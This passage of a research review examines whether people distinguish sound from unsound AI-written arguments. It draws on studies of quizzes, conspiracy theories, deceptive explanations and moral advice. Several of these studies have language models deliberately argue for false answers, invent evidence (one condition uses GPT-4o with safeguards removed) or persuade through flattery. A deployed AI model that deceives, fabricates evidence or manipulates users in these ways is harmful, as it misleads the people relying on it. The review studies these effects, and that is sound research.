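The Bayesian account also explains why arguments of the same form can differ so much in quality. "Nobody has seen this side effect, so the drug doesn't cause it" is an argument from ignorance, which textbooks traditionally list as a fallacy. If the drug would cause the side effect in one patient in ten, the argument is weak after a trial with 5 patients, which would miss the effect 59% of the time, but very strong after a trial with 50, which would miss it about 0.5% of the time.

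In *Can you tell I used ChatGPT?*, Karabelnicoff and Madsen tested a Bayesian model of this kind on emails. They recruited 308 professionals and analysed answers from 232, after dropping those who didn't finish, failed attention checks or were completely certain at the start. Participants read four exchanges at an imaginary marketing agency. In each, an employee asked for advice from a colleague, who was either reliable or unreliable and backed the advice with either evidence or opinion. People had written all the emails, but half of the participants saw the colleague's emails signed "(Edited by ChatGPT)". Before and after reading each exchange, participants estimated the chance that the employee would take the advice.

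Participants changed these estimates by about 21 points more, out of 100, when the colleague was reliable, about 19 points more when the argument was strong, and about 7 points less when they saw the ChatGPT label. Those who saw the label still favoured strong arguments over weak ones by about as much as everyone else did, so there was no sign that it made them more or less discerning.

The model's predictions accounted for about 86% of the variation in participants' final estimates, but a model can fit that well even if people revise their estimates only half as much as Bayes' rule requires, provided they revise them more when the rule requires a larger change. Karabelnicoff and Madsen used pilot ratings to choose their strong and weak arguments and took the model's numbers from the same pilot, so O'Keefe's objection applies here too. Participants were also predicting how a fictional employee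 would react to the advice, which may differ from how they would have reacted themselves.

### Weak arguments that look strong

Suppose an AI writes a bad argument with statistics, references and a confident tone. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that readers with little interest in the topic will rely on these features as cues and accept the argument. Interested readers will do better only if they can find the flaw. Someone who cares a great deal about a medical question but can't assess the statistics will also rely on cues.

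The strength of an argument can also change what readers think of the writer. In the 1981 experiment, students rated the speaker's qualifications 2.7 points higher on an 11-point scale when he gave strong arguments, but only 1.1 points higher when they believed the report came from the Princeton professor's commission. Beyond this, the model is little help in judging soundness, because an argument counts as strong if it leaves careful readers with favourable thoughts, even if it contains a fallacy that none of them detects.

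Argumentative theory gives more reason for optimism. It predicts that people will treat an AI's arguments as someone else's and examine them critically. This should help them catch mistakes in reasoning, like those in the logic problems, because they have everything they need to find the error. It would do little against an invented fact, such as Claude's claim that early monastery records called the reformer "Luther Martin", because readers can't learn what the records contain by examining the argument. And when people ask chatbots to argue for things they already believe, they may regard the result as their own argument and judge it as leniently as they judge their others.

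On the Bayesian account, a polished argument should be treated as weaker evidence as polish becomes easier to produce. Suppose that, before language models, a reader could expect to find a well-written, well-referenced case for 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Finding such a case would have a likelihood ratio of 3, enough to raise a reader's confidence in the claim from 50% to 75%. If an AI can supply one for 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones, the ratio falls to 1.06 and the reader's confidence should rise only to 51%. Readers who keep using the old ratio will accept too many bad arguments. Marking down everything from an AI, as the participants in the email study did, leads readers to dismiss good arguments along with bad ones. Readers would do better to give weight to the parts that are harder to supply for a false claim, such as a step they can check or a source they can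 look up.

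## Do accurate AI arguments persuade more than false ones on factual questions?

If readers respond to the quality of an argument, AI arguments for true claims should persuade them more than arguments for false ones, because true claims usually have more real evidence to support them. This extra persuasiveness is called a truth advantage.

Accurate AI arguments could persuade more than false ones even if readers can't judge whether an argument is sound, because readers may already know which conclusions are true. Researchers therefore also need to know what people would have believed without the argument.

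### A quiz with a persuader

Liu and colleagues compared how well accurate and false AI arguments persuade in their first quiz, which had 1,242 American participants. Of these, 180 answered ten two-option questions alone. Another 354 answered while chatting with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 354 more each chatted with one of the remaining 354 participants, whose job was to persuade them. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders earned a £10 bonus, twice the basic fee. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner's input might not be helpful, and they were not allowed to search the web.

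| | Correct answers | Change from answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70.2% | |
| Claude argued for the right answer | 82.4% | +12.2 points |
| A human argued for the right answer | 78.0% | +7.8 points |
| Claude argued for the wrong answer | 55.1% | −15.1 points |
| A human argued for the wrong answer | 62.4% | −7.8 points |

The quiz takers chose the answer Claude was arguing for 82.4% of the time when it was right and 44.9% of the time when it was wrong. People who answered alone chose the right answer 70.2% of the time and the wrong one 29.8% of the time. The d′, a measure of how well people told right answers from wrong ones, was 1.06 both with Claude and without. On the same scale, Claude moved people 0.40 standard deviations towards its answer whether that answer was right or wrong. The quiz takers seem to have resisted the wrong answers because of what they already knew, and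 these averages give no evidence that they also found Claude's arguments for them less convincing.

This calculation is rough because it averages over questions of very different difficulty. Some were so easy that an argument for the right answer could raise accuracy by almost nothing. One asked whether the longest river in South America is the Amazon or the "Oiticica", a name the researchers had made up. When Liu and colleagues left out the 12 questions that more than 90% of people answered correctly on their own, Claude's arguments for right answers raised accuracy by 15.3 points and its arguments for wrong answers lowered it by 10.9. Accurate arguments may therefore persuade slightly more than false ones on harder questions, although the full set of questions seemed to show the opposite.

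In a follow-up that replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories, 374 people took a quiz with DeepSeek v3 and 185 took it alone. Accuracy was 75.3% for those working alone, 83.6% when DeepSeek argued for the right answer, and 57.8% when it argued for the wrong one. The loss from wrong arguments was about twice the gain from right ones, and it remains larger on the d′ scale. Again, the easy questions may have limited the gain.

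Changes in the quiz takers' behavior over the ten questions are better evidence that they could tell arguments for right answers from arguments for wrong ones. With each question, they became about 1.6 points less likely to follow Claude when it argued for a wrong answer. When it argued for a right answer, the decline was only 0.45 points per question and not statistically significant. If they had simply begun to ignore Claude, the two declines should have been similar. However, the analysis was exploratory, and the difference between the declines is small enough that the finding needs to be replicated.

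Talking to Claude made quiz takers more confident but not more accurate. Those who had Claude as a partner reported an average confidence of 78.9%, compared with 66.5% for those working alone. Since Claude argued for the right answer about half the time, their overall accuracy was about 69%, slightly below the 70% for people working alone.

### Arguments for and against conspiracy theories

Prior knowledge matters less if people start out undecided. Costello and colleagues asked each of their 3,996 American participants to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and kept only people who put the chance that it was true between 25% and 75%. Each participant then discussed the theory with an AI that either promoted or debunked it, and rated their belief again. Participants typically sent four or five messages.

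The researchers allowed the AI to invent evidence in every experiment except the third. The table shows the average change in belief, in points out of 100.

| Model | AI promoted the theory | AI debunked the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Experiment 2: standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Experiment 3: GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
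| Experiment 4: Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Experiment 4: Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Experiment 4: Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When GPT-4o was allowed to lie, it was about as persuasive when promoting theories as when debunking them. Among the newer models, Claude and Grok were somewhat better at promoting theories, and Gemini was better at debunking them. Nearly all the theories were false, so if the truth had a consistent advantage, the debunking numbers in the right-hand column would be consistently larger than the promoting ones.

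One participant's confidence that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after standard GPT-4o supplied invented evidence. In the first experiment, participants rated the arguments of the AI promoting a conspiracy theory as stronger than those of the AI debunking one, at 4.11 against 3.84 out of 5. The second experiment produced a similar difference. However, Costello and colleagues report that the debunking AI got better ratings in a combined analysis of all four experiments, so the first two results don't establish that people generally prefer misleading arguments.

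In the first experiment, accurate arguments produced large changes in belief more often than false ones did, a difference the averages do not show. Debunking changed the beliefs of 16% of participants by at least 40 points, while promotion did so for only 7%. Costello and colleagues suggest that the truth may have an advantage in producing large changes of mind. The scale could explain part of this difference. Someone who started above 60 could not rise by 40 points, and someone who started below 40 could not fall by 40. The average starting point was 55, so more people probably had room for a large fall than for a large rise.

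People who trusted AI more also shifted their beliefs further in whichever direction the AI argued. Their trust seems to have lowered their standard for accepting an argument.

### Taking away the freedom to lie

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it promoted theories, the share of its claims that were false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. Its debunking remained about as persuasive, but its arguments for the theories lost nearly two-thirds of their effect.

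Some of that loss occurred because GPT-4o didn't promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often argued against it while laying out the facts. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. But even when GPT-4o did promote the theory, its effect was only 64% as large as when it could lie. Costello and colleagues then compared the conversations where it promoted the theory with debunking conversations about theories it would also have promoted. Promotion changed belief by about 3 points less than debunking did.

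Accurate arguments persuaded more than false ones once the AI had to use real evidence. This suggests that readers respond to the strength of the evidence, since their views shifted less when the AI had less evidence to offer. In the earlier experiments, they apparently gave invented evidence about as much weight as real evidence.

The model could evidently mislead people with mostly true claims. When its arguments were accurate, people still became 4.6 points more confident in the theories on average. Costello and colleagues found that belief rose by about 11 points even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting the theories in each of the first two experiments.

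GPT-5.2, the other model in the fourth experiment, behaved as though it had received the accuracy instruction. It argued for the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and argued against it in most of the others. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points as a result. This doesn't show how well participants can judge arguments, because most of them never saw a serious case for the theory.

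### Corrections and social media posts

After talking to an AI that promoted a conspiracy theory, participants were told that it might have used false information. A new instance of GPT-4o then read the conversation and rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. One participant's belief in chemtrails fell from 99% to 10%. In the fourth experiment, people who had talked to a debunking AI also had a corrective conversation, and the effect of the debunking persisted.

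The corrections show that a false argument need not do lasting harm if someone soon points out its errors, but not that people would have found those errors themselves. The researchers had told participants that they had probably seen false claims, so some may have deferred to the correction without weighing it. The second conversation also immediately followed the first, whereas in ordinary life a correction may come much later or not at all.

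In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. Debunking cut the share of people willing to post in support of the theory by 23.9 percentage points and raised the share willing to post against it by 22.2 points. When Claude or Grok promoted the theory, the share willing to post in support rose by less than 9 points, and neither increase was statistically significant. Gemini had an even smaller effect.

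This large asymmetry in favour of the truth probably doesn't reflect a difference in how people judged the arguments. Promotion and debunking had changed private beliefs by similar amounts, and the asymmetry was just as large among people whose beliefs had not moved towards the AI's position. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about sharing things that might be false because it can damage their reputation. Someone could find the case for a conspiracy theory convincing and still not want to share it.

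### How deceptive explanations can beat honest ones

The quiz and conspiracy experiments classified arguments by their conclusions, so they can't show whether people noticed bad reasoning. Danry and colleagues' study can show more about this because they labelled the validity of each explanation separately. Their 1,192 participants each rated 20 statements, with about half of the participants seeing news headlines and the rest seeing trivia. After rating a statement from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), participants learned whether an AI considered it true or false, and could revise their rating. About half of these verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation by GPT-3.

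Deceptive explanations changed people's ratings of headlines more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points more for true headlines and 0.29 more for false ones. This comparison may favour deception because it measures how far people moved. Someone who already rates a true headline 4.5 out of 5 can rise by only half a point after an honest explanation, but can fall by 3.5 after a deceptive one.

Comparing deceptive verdicts with and without explanations avoids this problem. Wrongly calling a false headline true raised belief in it by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. Wrongly calling a true headline false lowered belief in it by 1.72 points, and adding an explanation lowered it by another 0.72. With trivia, the verdict had a large effect, but adding an explanation had no significant further effect. People who knew little about a trivia item may have deferred to the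 AI.

Deceptive explanations won even though, for false headlines, invalid reasoning made them less convincing. These results are compatible because deceptive explanations can be valid and honest ones invalid, as happened with a true headline about President Biden visiting American troops in Poland:

- The honest explanation was that Biden was in Poland in March. This is invalid, because he could have gone to Poland without visiting any troops.
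- The deceptive explanation was that Biden had never visited troops in Poland, only troops in Germany. This is valid, because the headline would have to be false if the explanation were true.

A reader who judged validity perfectly but knew nothing about Biden's travels would prefer the deceptive explanation. Bad reasoning can therefore make a deceptive explanation less persuasive while deceptive explanations as a group still persuade more than honest ones.

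The evidence that people notice invalid reasoning is fairly weak. Danry and colleagues found an effect of validity for false headlines, but it rests on only about 14 deceptive explanations, and an effect that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if validity made no difference. They found no significant effect for true headlines or for trivia. (The later published version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), reports 11,780 observations from the 589 people who saw headlines.) Some of the invalid explanations were also easy to reject. For example, one false headline claimed that Michelle Obama had filed for divorce, and GPT-3 supported it with a quotation about voting for Hillary Clinton.

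In a further analysis, Danry and colleagues had GPT-4 estimate how believable the public would find each premise and how well it would seem to support the AI's verdict. Deceptive explanations persuaded people more when their premises seemed to support the verdict. How believable the premises were made no significant difference. GPT-4's estimates are a poor substitute for asking the public, but the pattern is what one would expect if readers are better at judging whether a claim is relevant than whether it is true.

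### Arguments about common sense

In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI arguments could change people's minds about matters of common knowledge. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from two collections that researchers use to test common sense in AI, and kept the right answer and one wrong answer to each. GPT-4o then wrote a reason for and a reason against each answer. One question asked where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. GPT-4o's argument against the right answer, the bedroom, was that many people share their bedrooms.

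Participants rated the answers from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), giving 3,000 ratings in all. Palta and colleagues compared these with ratings that other people had given in an earlier study without seeing any reasons. Averaging their results over the two collections gives the following figures:

| Reason shown | Right answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.23 | 2.38 | 1.85 |
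| For the answer | 3.88 | 2.84 | 1.04 |
| Against the answer | 3.00 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
| Both | 3.53 | 2.32 | 1.21 |

Reasons for wrong answers made those answers seem more likely, but reasons for right answers, surprisingly, made those answers seem less likely. Palta and colleagues suggest that people may take an argument for something obvious as a sign that it isn't obvious. For example, someone who reads three sentences on why a bedroom is a plausible place to listen to the radio might start to doubt that it is.

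An honest adviser would argue for right answers and against wrong ones. In the table, those arguments give ratings of 3.88 for right answers and 1.91 for wrong ones, a gap of 1.97, which is only slightly larger than the 1.85 gap without advice. A deceptive adviser would do the reverse, giving ratings of 3.00 and 2.84 and shrinking the gap to 0.16. The honest adviser has less room to help because people already rated the right answers highly. Still, these results show no sign of a truth advantage, and the deceptive adviser would do a great deal of damage on questions that people could answer well alone.

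Some of the raters' changes may have been reasonable. The wrong answers were mostly unlikely rather than impossible, and reading a reason could alert raters to a real possibility they had overlooked, such as a dropped glass bouncing because it landed on a trampoline. Raising an answer from "technically possible" towards "plausible" after reading such a reason isn't necessarily a mistake. It is harder to defend rating a bedroom as a much less likely place for private listening because some people share one, since the question hadn't mentioned anyone else.

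### Why the truth has so little advantage

The simplest explanation is that readers can't check the premises, such as Claude's claim about the monastery records. The results in *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?* (Yeo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fit this explanation. In the study, 602 people read deceptive AI arguments on social issues, and those who knew little about a topic shifted their opinions especially far when the AI manipulated information or exploited uncertainty. Ten other people, who thought aloud as they read, were persuaded by several of the arguments because the overall story was plausible, even when they distrusted particular details. Since everyone read deceptive arguments, the experiment can't show whether honest ones would have done better.

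People also changed their minds on common-sense questions, such as whether a bedroom is usually private, which they could answer without looking anything up. Lack of knowledge therefore can't be the whole explanation. In that experiment, the arguments may have persuaded people by drawing their attention to unusual circumstances, which they then treated as more likely than they were.

Another possible explanation is that false arguments can be neater than true ones. An honest writer has to work with the evidence that exists, including studies that are inconclusive or hard to explain, while a liar can invent a study with exactly the right result. In support of this, promotion became much less persuasive when GPT-4o was instructed to be accurate and could no longer make things up.

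The first two conspiracy experiments suggest that invented evidence isn't generally more persuasive than real evidence, because the AI promoting the theories did only about as well as the AI arguing against them. The models that lied most also weren't the most persuasive. When promoting theories, Claude Opus 4.6 made false claims 41% of the time and raised belief by 23 points, while Gemini 3 Pro made them 89% of the time and raised belief by 16. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison proves little by itself. Together, the results suggest that invention mainly makes up for a shortage of real evidence. That would explain why the two sides were about equal when both could lie, and why the side arguing for the truth did better when neither could. Confident wording and a large number of claims may help either side.

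In all four sets of experiments, the models were also instructed to argue for a given side. A model that gives a wrong answer by mistake may behave differently, and its arguments could be more or less convincing. It has not been told to defend a false answer, which removes the reason to invent a monastery record when a reader has doubts. It may also express uncertainty, whereas the quiz prompt told the persuader never to add disclaimers.

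On the other hand, unintended mistakes are likely to occur on harder questions. A model would almost never name the Oiticica as South America's longest river unless someone told it to, and most readers would know better. When a model gets a difficult medical or legal question wrong, few readers will know the answer, so they lack the protection that prior knowledge gave people in the quiz. Readers also have less reason to be suspicious. Liu and colleagues warned people that their partner might be unhelpful, and it gave them bad advice about half the time. Someone whose chatbot has been right the last fifty times may not look closely at the next answer.

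In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, the models explained their own answers and were not instructed to deceive. Participants could tell the models' wrong answers from their correct ones only a little better than by guessing.

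## Do good reasons persuade more than bad ones on moral and philosophical questions?

Moral questions have no agreed answer key, so researchers can't compare arguments for right and wrong answers as they did in the quiz. Instead, they can keep the advice the same and change the reasons given for it. If people weigh the reasons, the advice should influence them less when the reasons are worse or missing.

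### Deferring to advice and weighing reasons

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, distinguish being persuaded by an adviser's reasons from deference, which is adopting a view because the adviser recommends it. Someone who hears from a physicist that matter has more than four phases usually defers, since they have no way to check. But if a friend advises you against an expensive mountain bike and reminds you that you only want it for a flat, paved ride to work, you can see for yourself that the bike is a bad choice, even if your friend knows little about bikes. Advice often persuades in both ways at once, as when the friend's reasons are good and you also trust their opinion.

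Deferring to a physicist about physics is sensible, but many philosophers think that deferring on moral questions is not. It seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a friend or an ethics professor says so. One objection is that such a person never learns why it is wrong, and so has no reasons to apply to a new case. Some defenders of AI moral advisers reply that what matters is whether people make better decisions. Either way, a reader who only defers will accept a recommendation whether the argument for it is sound or unsound.

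### Selling a laptop to your uncle

Landes and colleagues used everyday dilemmas between self-interest and consideration for others. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200 and then learns it would sell for $300 online. In another, someone has promised to go to a birthday party and then gets the chance to see their favourite band. GPT-4o wrote four sentences of advice for each side of each dilemma.

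In the first study, 189 people in the UK read advice on six dilemmas and rated what should be done from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic one). Those who read selfish advice answered 13 to 15 points closer to the selfish end than those who read altruistic advice. Some believed the advice came from ChatGPT, and others believed it came from a man with a doctorate in philosophy. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, but his advice did not have a significantly greater effect.

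In the second study, 490 people answered one of two dilemmas, tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI, and then answered the dilemma again after reading its advice. The researchers had set AdviceAI to be either helpful or useless during the trial. When one participant asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, the useless version suggested trying interpretive dance and buying potted plants. Participants rated the useless version far lower than the helpful one. Yet when both versions afterward gave the same selfish advice about the dilemma, each shifted people's answers by about 17.6 points.

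These results rule out a simple form of deference, in which people follow advisers they think well of and ignore the rest. They do not show whether people were persuaded by the reasons or only because the advice looked sensible.

### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

The third study, with 663 people in the UK, was designed to separate these possibilities. Everyone used the helpful AdviceAI, and everyone received advice to take the selfish option. The researchers varied only what came with the recommendation:

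- **Good reasons.** This was the text from the earlier studies. For the laptop, it pointed out that the extra $100 could go towards education or better technology, and that the uncle would probably understand.
- **No reasons.** The recommendation came with a neutral restatement of the dilemma, which made it about as long as the others.
- **Absurd reasons.** One was that "laptops are known to become sentient" and might feel underappreciated if sold for $200. Another was that aliens might abduct the seller as a reward for shrewdness.

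Advice without reasons moved answers 6.9 points towards the selfish option, while advice with absurd reasons moved them 6.9 points away from it. Advice with good reasons did not have a significantly greater effect than advice without reasons. Across these two groups, the average answer fell from 25.3 to 16.9, which implies that advice with good reasons moved answers about 10 points towards the selfish option.

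That leaves a gap of about 3 points between good reasons and none, which could easily be due to chance. But the study was too small to show that good reasons add nothing. A rough calculation from the published statistics gives a 95% confidence interval from −1 to 7 points, so good reasons may have made no difference or may have doubled the effect of the advice.

Participants did notice the difference in quality. They agreed more strongly that AdviceAI had backed up its recommendation with good reasons when it had, and they were more likely to report that the reasons had made them rethink. These ratings alone would suggest that participants could tell a reasoned recommendation from a bare one, but there was little evidence of this in how they changed their answers.

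Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice that "seems good enough". On this account, readers check advice for obvious problems and follow it if they find none. This would explain why AdviceAI's bad record didn't put people off in the second study, since its final advice looked sensible, and why the sentient laptops did in the third.

### Were people really deferring?

People who weighed the reasons carefully could have produced much the same results. Anyone who reads the laptop dilemma already knows that $300 is more than $200 and that money is useful, and even the version without reasons repeats both prices. The "good" reasons therefore added little that a thoughtful reader hadn't considered. A better test would use a reason that few people would think of, such as that the uncle would be embarrassed to learn he had cost a relative $100.

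The good reasons also may not have been very good. In the first study, participants rated the quality of the selfish advice 39 out of 100 on average and the altruistic advice 79, though some of that gap may reflect agreement with the altruistic conclusion. The third study used only selfish advice, because selfish advice had moved people more in the second. So it can't show whether reasons for the altruistic choice, such as the value of keeping a promise, would have made a bare recommendation more persuasive.

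A shift after a bare recommendation doesn't have to be deference either. Someone told to sell to the stranger might think about the case for doing so and be persuaded by reasons they came up with themselves. No group answered the same question twice without advice, so some of the shift could also come from answering again. But repetition can't explain all of it, because altruistic advice moved answers in the opposite direction in the second study.

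The absurd reasons show that people read the advice, but it takes no skill to reject the idea that a laptop is sentient. Suppose AdviceAI had instead argued that the promise to the uncle can't be binding, because it would lapse if he said he no longer wanted the laptop. This argument is mistaken because the uncle's power to waive the promise doesn't let the person who made it do the same. Someone checking only for obvious nonsense would probably accept the argument, while someone weighing the reasons might catch the error. Landes and colleagues' account predicts that the flawed argument would persuade about as well as a good one, but their experiment didn't include anything like it.

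The shift away from the absurd advice is also hard to explain by a failure to defer alone, because a reader who ignored AdviceAI would not have shifted at all. On the Bayesian account of argument, the explanation may be that an adviser with a good reason would normally give it, so a ridiculous reason suggests that there isn't a better one. Landes and colleagues had not predicted the reversal and advise caution about it.

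### Advice on pushing a man off a bridge

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl found a similar pattern with a much more extreme dilemma in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), later published as *Justification optional* (2026). They asked 1,269 people about the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing a stranger in front of a trolley would save five others. Participants first read advice that ChatGPT had written in December 2022 for an earlier experiment, *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023). ChatGPT had argued for pushing the stranger under some wordings of the question and against it under others.

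Some participants saw the whole answer, and others saw only the recommendation, with the argument removed. The researchers also credited the advice either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed moral adviser. The table shows how many participants then said that pushing the stranger was right.

| | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without argument | 77% | 23% |
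| Moral adviser, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, without argument | 78% | 19% |

The direction of the advice changed the result by 43 to 59 percentage points. Removing the argument made no significant difference in any of the four comparisons, and the advice had slightly more influence without it. As in the laptop study, people still thought better of advice that came with an argument. On a scale from 0 to 6, they rated the plausibility of ChatGPT's advice 3.95 with an argument and 3.29 without.

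Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find moral dilemmas uncomfortable, take any advice as a way out, and then justify following it to themselves. They point out that participants who followed advice attributed to ChatGPT rated it as more plausible than did those who followed the same advice attributed to a moral adviser, even though they gave ChatGPT less moral authority. Without an authority to justify their choice, they may have told themselves that the advice made sense. But they may also have expected less of a chatbot in 2023 and been more impressed by what it wrote.

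The experiment had no group without advice, and participants gave no answer before reading the advice, so the number who changed their minds is unknown. Krügel and colleagues also counted only people who could correctly say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was, which may have made the advice look more influential than it was. The reasons were again mostly obvious, since anyone who reads the dilemma knows that five lives are at stake against one. Both studies share this weakness, so their agreement is less reassuring than if one had used reasons that readers had not already thought of.

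Explanations may matter more when people can learn something new from them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used questions with correct answers, covering physics, probability, logic and facts. Conversations with an AI persuaded people substantially more than a bare message stating which answer was correct. This doesn't prove that the reasons made the difference, because an AI can also persuade people in other ways during a conversation, and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

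Jones and colleagues also found that an AI's past accuracy affected how often people followed it only if they learned the right answer after each conversation. With that feedback, people followed a consistently accurate AI 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without it, they followed the accurate AI 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%. People who take bad moral advice seldom get such clear feedback.

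### When the AI argues back

Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, gave people arguments against the view they had just expressed, whereas the advice in the studies on laptops and trolleys didn't respond to anything the participant had said. 56 adults aged 19 to 28 and 74 aged 65 to 83 each judged the footbridge dilemma and a version in which pulling a switch diverts the trolley towards a single person. They then watched a video of ChatGPT arguing for the opposite answer from five perspectives, read the arguments aloud and judged again.

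About a third of all participants changed sides, 32% on the switch dilemma and 37% on the footbridge dilemma. Among the older adults, the figures were 39% and 41%. The difference between the age groups was not quite statistically significant. Age was also hard to separate from unfamiliarity with the technology, since 84% of the younger group had used a language model before, compared with only 12% of the older group.

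Some people change their answers to these dilemmas without hearing any argument. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people to judge six such dilemmas twice, about a week apart. On average, 14% of the judgments switched sides, and 10% did so for the footbridge dilemma. The comparison with Tamura and colleagues is rough. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's scale had a neutral midpoint that people could choose, which would have lowered their count of reversals. But Tamura's participants gave both answers on the same day, and the experimenter reminded them of the first one, so they had less reason to change their answers unprompted. ChatGPT's arguments probably caused many of the reversals in Tamura's study.

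Tamura and colleagues can't show that the arguments had to be good to persuade, because they had no group that read weak arguments and none that learned only that ChatGPT disagreed. They also didn't test whether the same case would have had the same effect coming from a person. Wolff's doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg offers some evidence on this last question. Wolff found that people's moral choices became much less stable when advice opposed them, and that advice from AI and from humans had comparable effects.

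Tamura and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were no more likely to change sides. People were more likely to do so if they had low confidence in their first answer (on the switch dilemma) or found the decision difficult (on both dilemmas). Tamura and colleagues take this as a sign that participants evaluated the content of the counterargument instead of simply deferring. But participants in the AdviceAI experiments, who paid little attention to the adviser's reputation, also followed recommendations that came without new reasons. Trust in AI could therefore be irrelevant even if most people were deferring to an argument that looked good enough.

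The effects of a longer exchange can last at least two weeks. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o, one arguing from deontological rules and the other from utilitarian consequences. Each group moved towards its chatbot's moral theory. Right after the conversations, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73.

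Lyu and colleagues conclude that participants had internalised the arguments. But a view someone adopts on another's authority can last just as long. Participants also judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers. In a second experiment, the conversations also affected people's views on public policy, which suggests they had learned more than a set of answers. Neither experiment compared good arguments with bad ones.

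### The missing experiment

The closest test of argument quality on a moral question predates chatbots. Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, gave people either a strong or a weak argument defending consensual incest between adult siblings. The strong argument was more persuasive, but only among people who had extra time to reflect. In two larger replications with Czech students, reported in a 2022 paper with the same main title, the strength of the argument had no significant effect among 347 students and a very small one among 717. Extra time made no difference in either replication.

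We found no experiment that gave ordinary readers matched sound and unsound philosophical arguments written by AI. The studies in this section also all concern ethics, so they don't show how people respond to AI arguments about other philosophical questions, such as free will or personal identity.

An experiment to fill the gap could use questions on which few people have firm opinions, with arguments whose main point isn't already in the question. For example, can we wrong the dead? A language model might produce these two versions of an argument:

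- You can wrong a living person by breaking a promise to her, even if she never finds out. So the fact that a dead person will never find out doesn't show that you can't wrong her.
- You can wrong a living person by breaking a promise to her, even before she finds out. So the fact that a dead person will never find out doesn't show that you can't wrong her.

The first argument is valid, but the second isn't, because the living person may find out later, and perhaps breaking the promise wrongs her only if she does. Like the internship arguments, the two reach the same conclusion by different reasoning. A third group would read the conclusion with neutral filler in place of the argument, and a fourth would read nothing. Everyone would give their opinion before and after, and those who read an argument would also rate it. The researchers would need many such pairs, with arguments on both sides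 of each question. Philosophers who disagree about the answers should confirm which versions are flawed.

If people defer to whatever seems good enough, the valid argument, the flawed one and the bare conclusion should all move them about equally. If they weigh the reasons, the valid argument should move them most. The two arguments might also be equally persuasive, but more persuasive than the bare conclusion, which would mean that readers want to see an argument but don't check whether it works. The laptop and footbridge studies could not have detected this third pattern.

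If answers varied as much as they did in the laptop study, the experiment would need about 830 readers for each of two versions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between them. Landes and colleagues had about 220.

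## Can readers spot a fallacy, and does it matter who they think wrote it?

A reader who accepts a bad argument may be unable to find the flaw or may not have looked for one. Nobody asked the Nijmegen students who read about oral exams to look for errors, and almost none of the thoughts they listed mentioned one. Other researchers told readers to look for flaws, so their experiments show how well people find them when they try, which is probably better than they do in ordinary reading.

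### Rating the logic of news comments

Nahar and colleagues told 505 Americans that their study was about errors in reasoning. Each participant then rated the logic of 32 comments on news stories, from 1 (not at all accurate) to 5 (completely accurate). The researchers had screened out politically charged stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy. One of these argued that fear of snakes had long saved lives in Nepal, so people should stick to the tradition. This counts as an appeal to tradition, though a reader could reasonably object that saving lives is a good reason to keep a tradition.

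The researchers gave five groups different information about who wrote the comments, though people had written all of them with AI assistance. The table shows the average ratings.

| Stated author | Fallacy-free comments | Fallacious comments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None given | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 |
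| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 |

Every group rated the fallacious comments lower than the fallacy-free ones, so readers who are looking for bad reasoning can recognise some of it. But they were worse at telling the two apart when they believed that a person was the main author, and the gap in ratings was about two-thirds smaller. A higher opinion of human writers doesn't by itself explain this, because it should have raised the ratings of the fallacy-free comments too. Those ratings didn't rise, although at 3.8 out of 5 they had room to.

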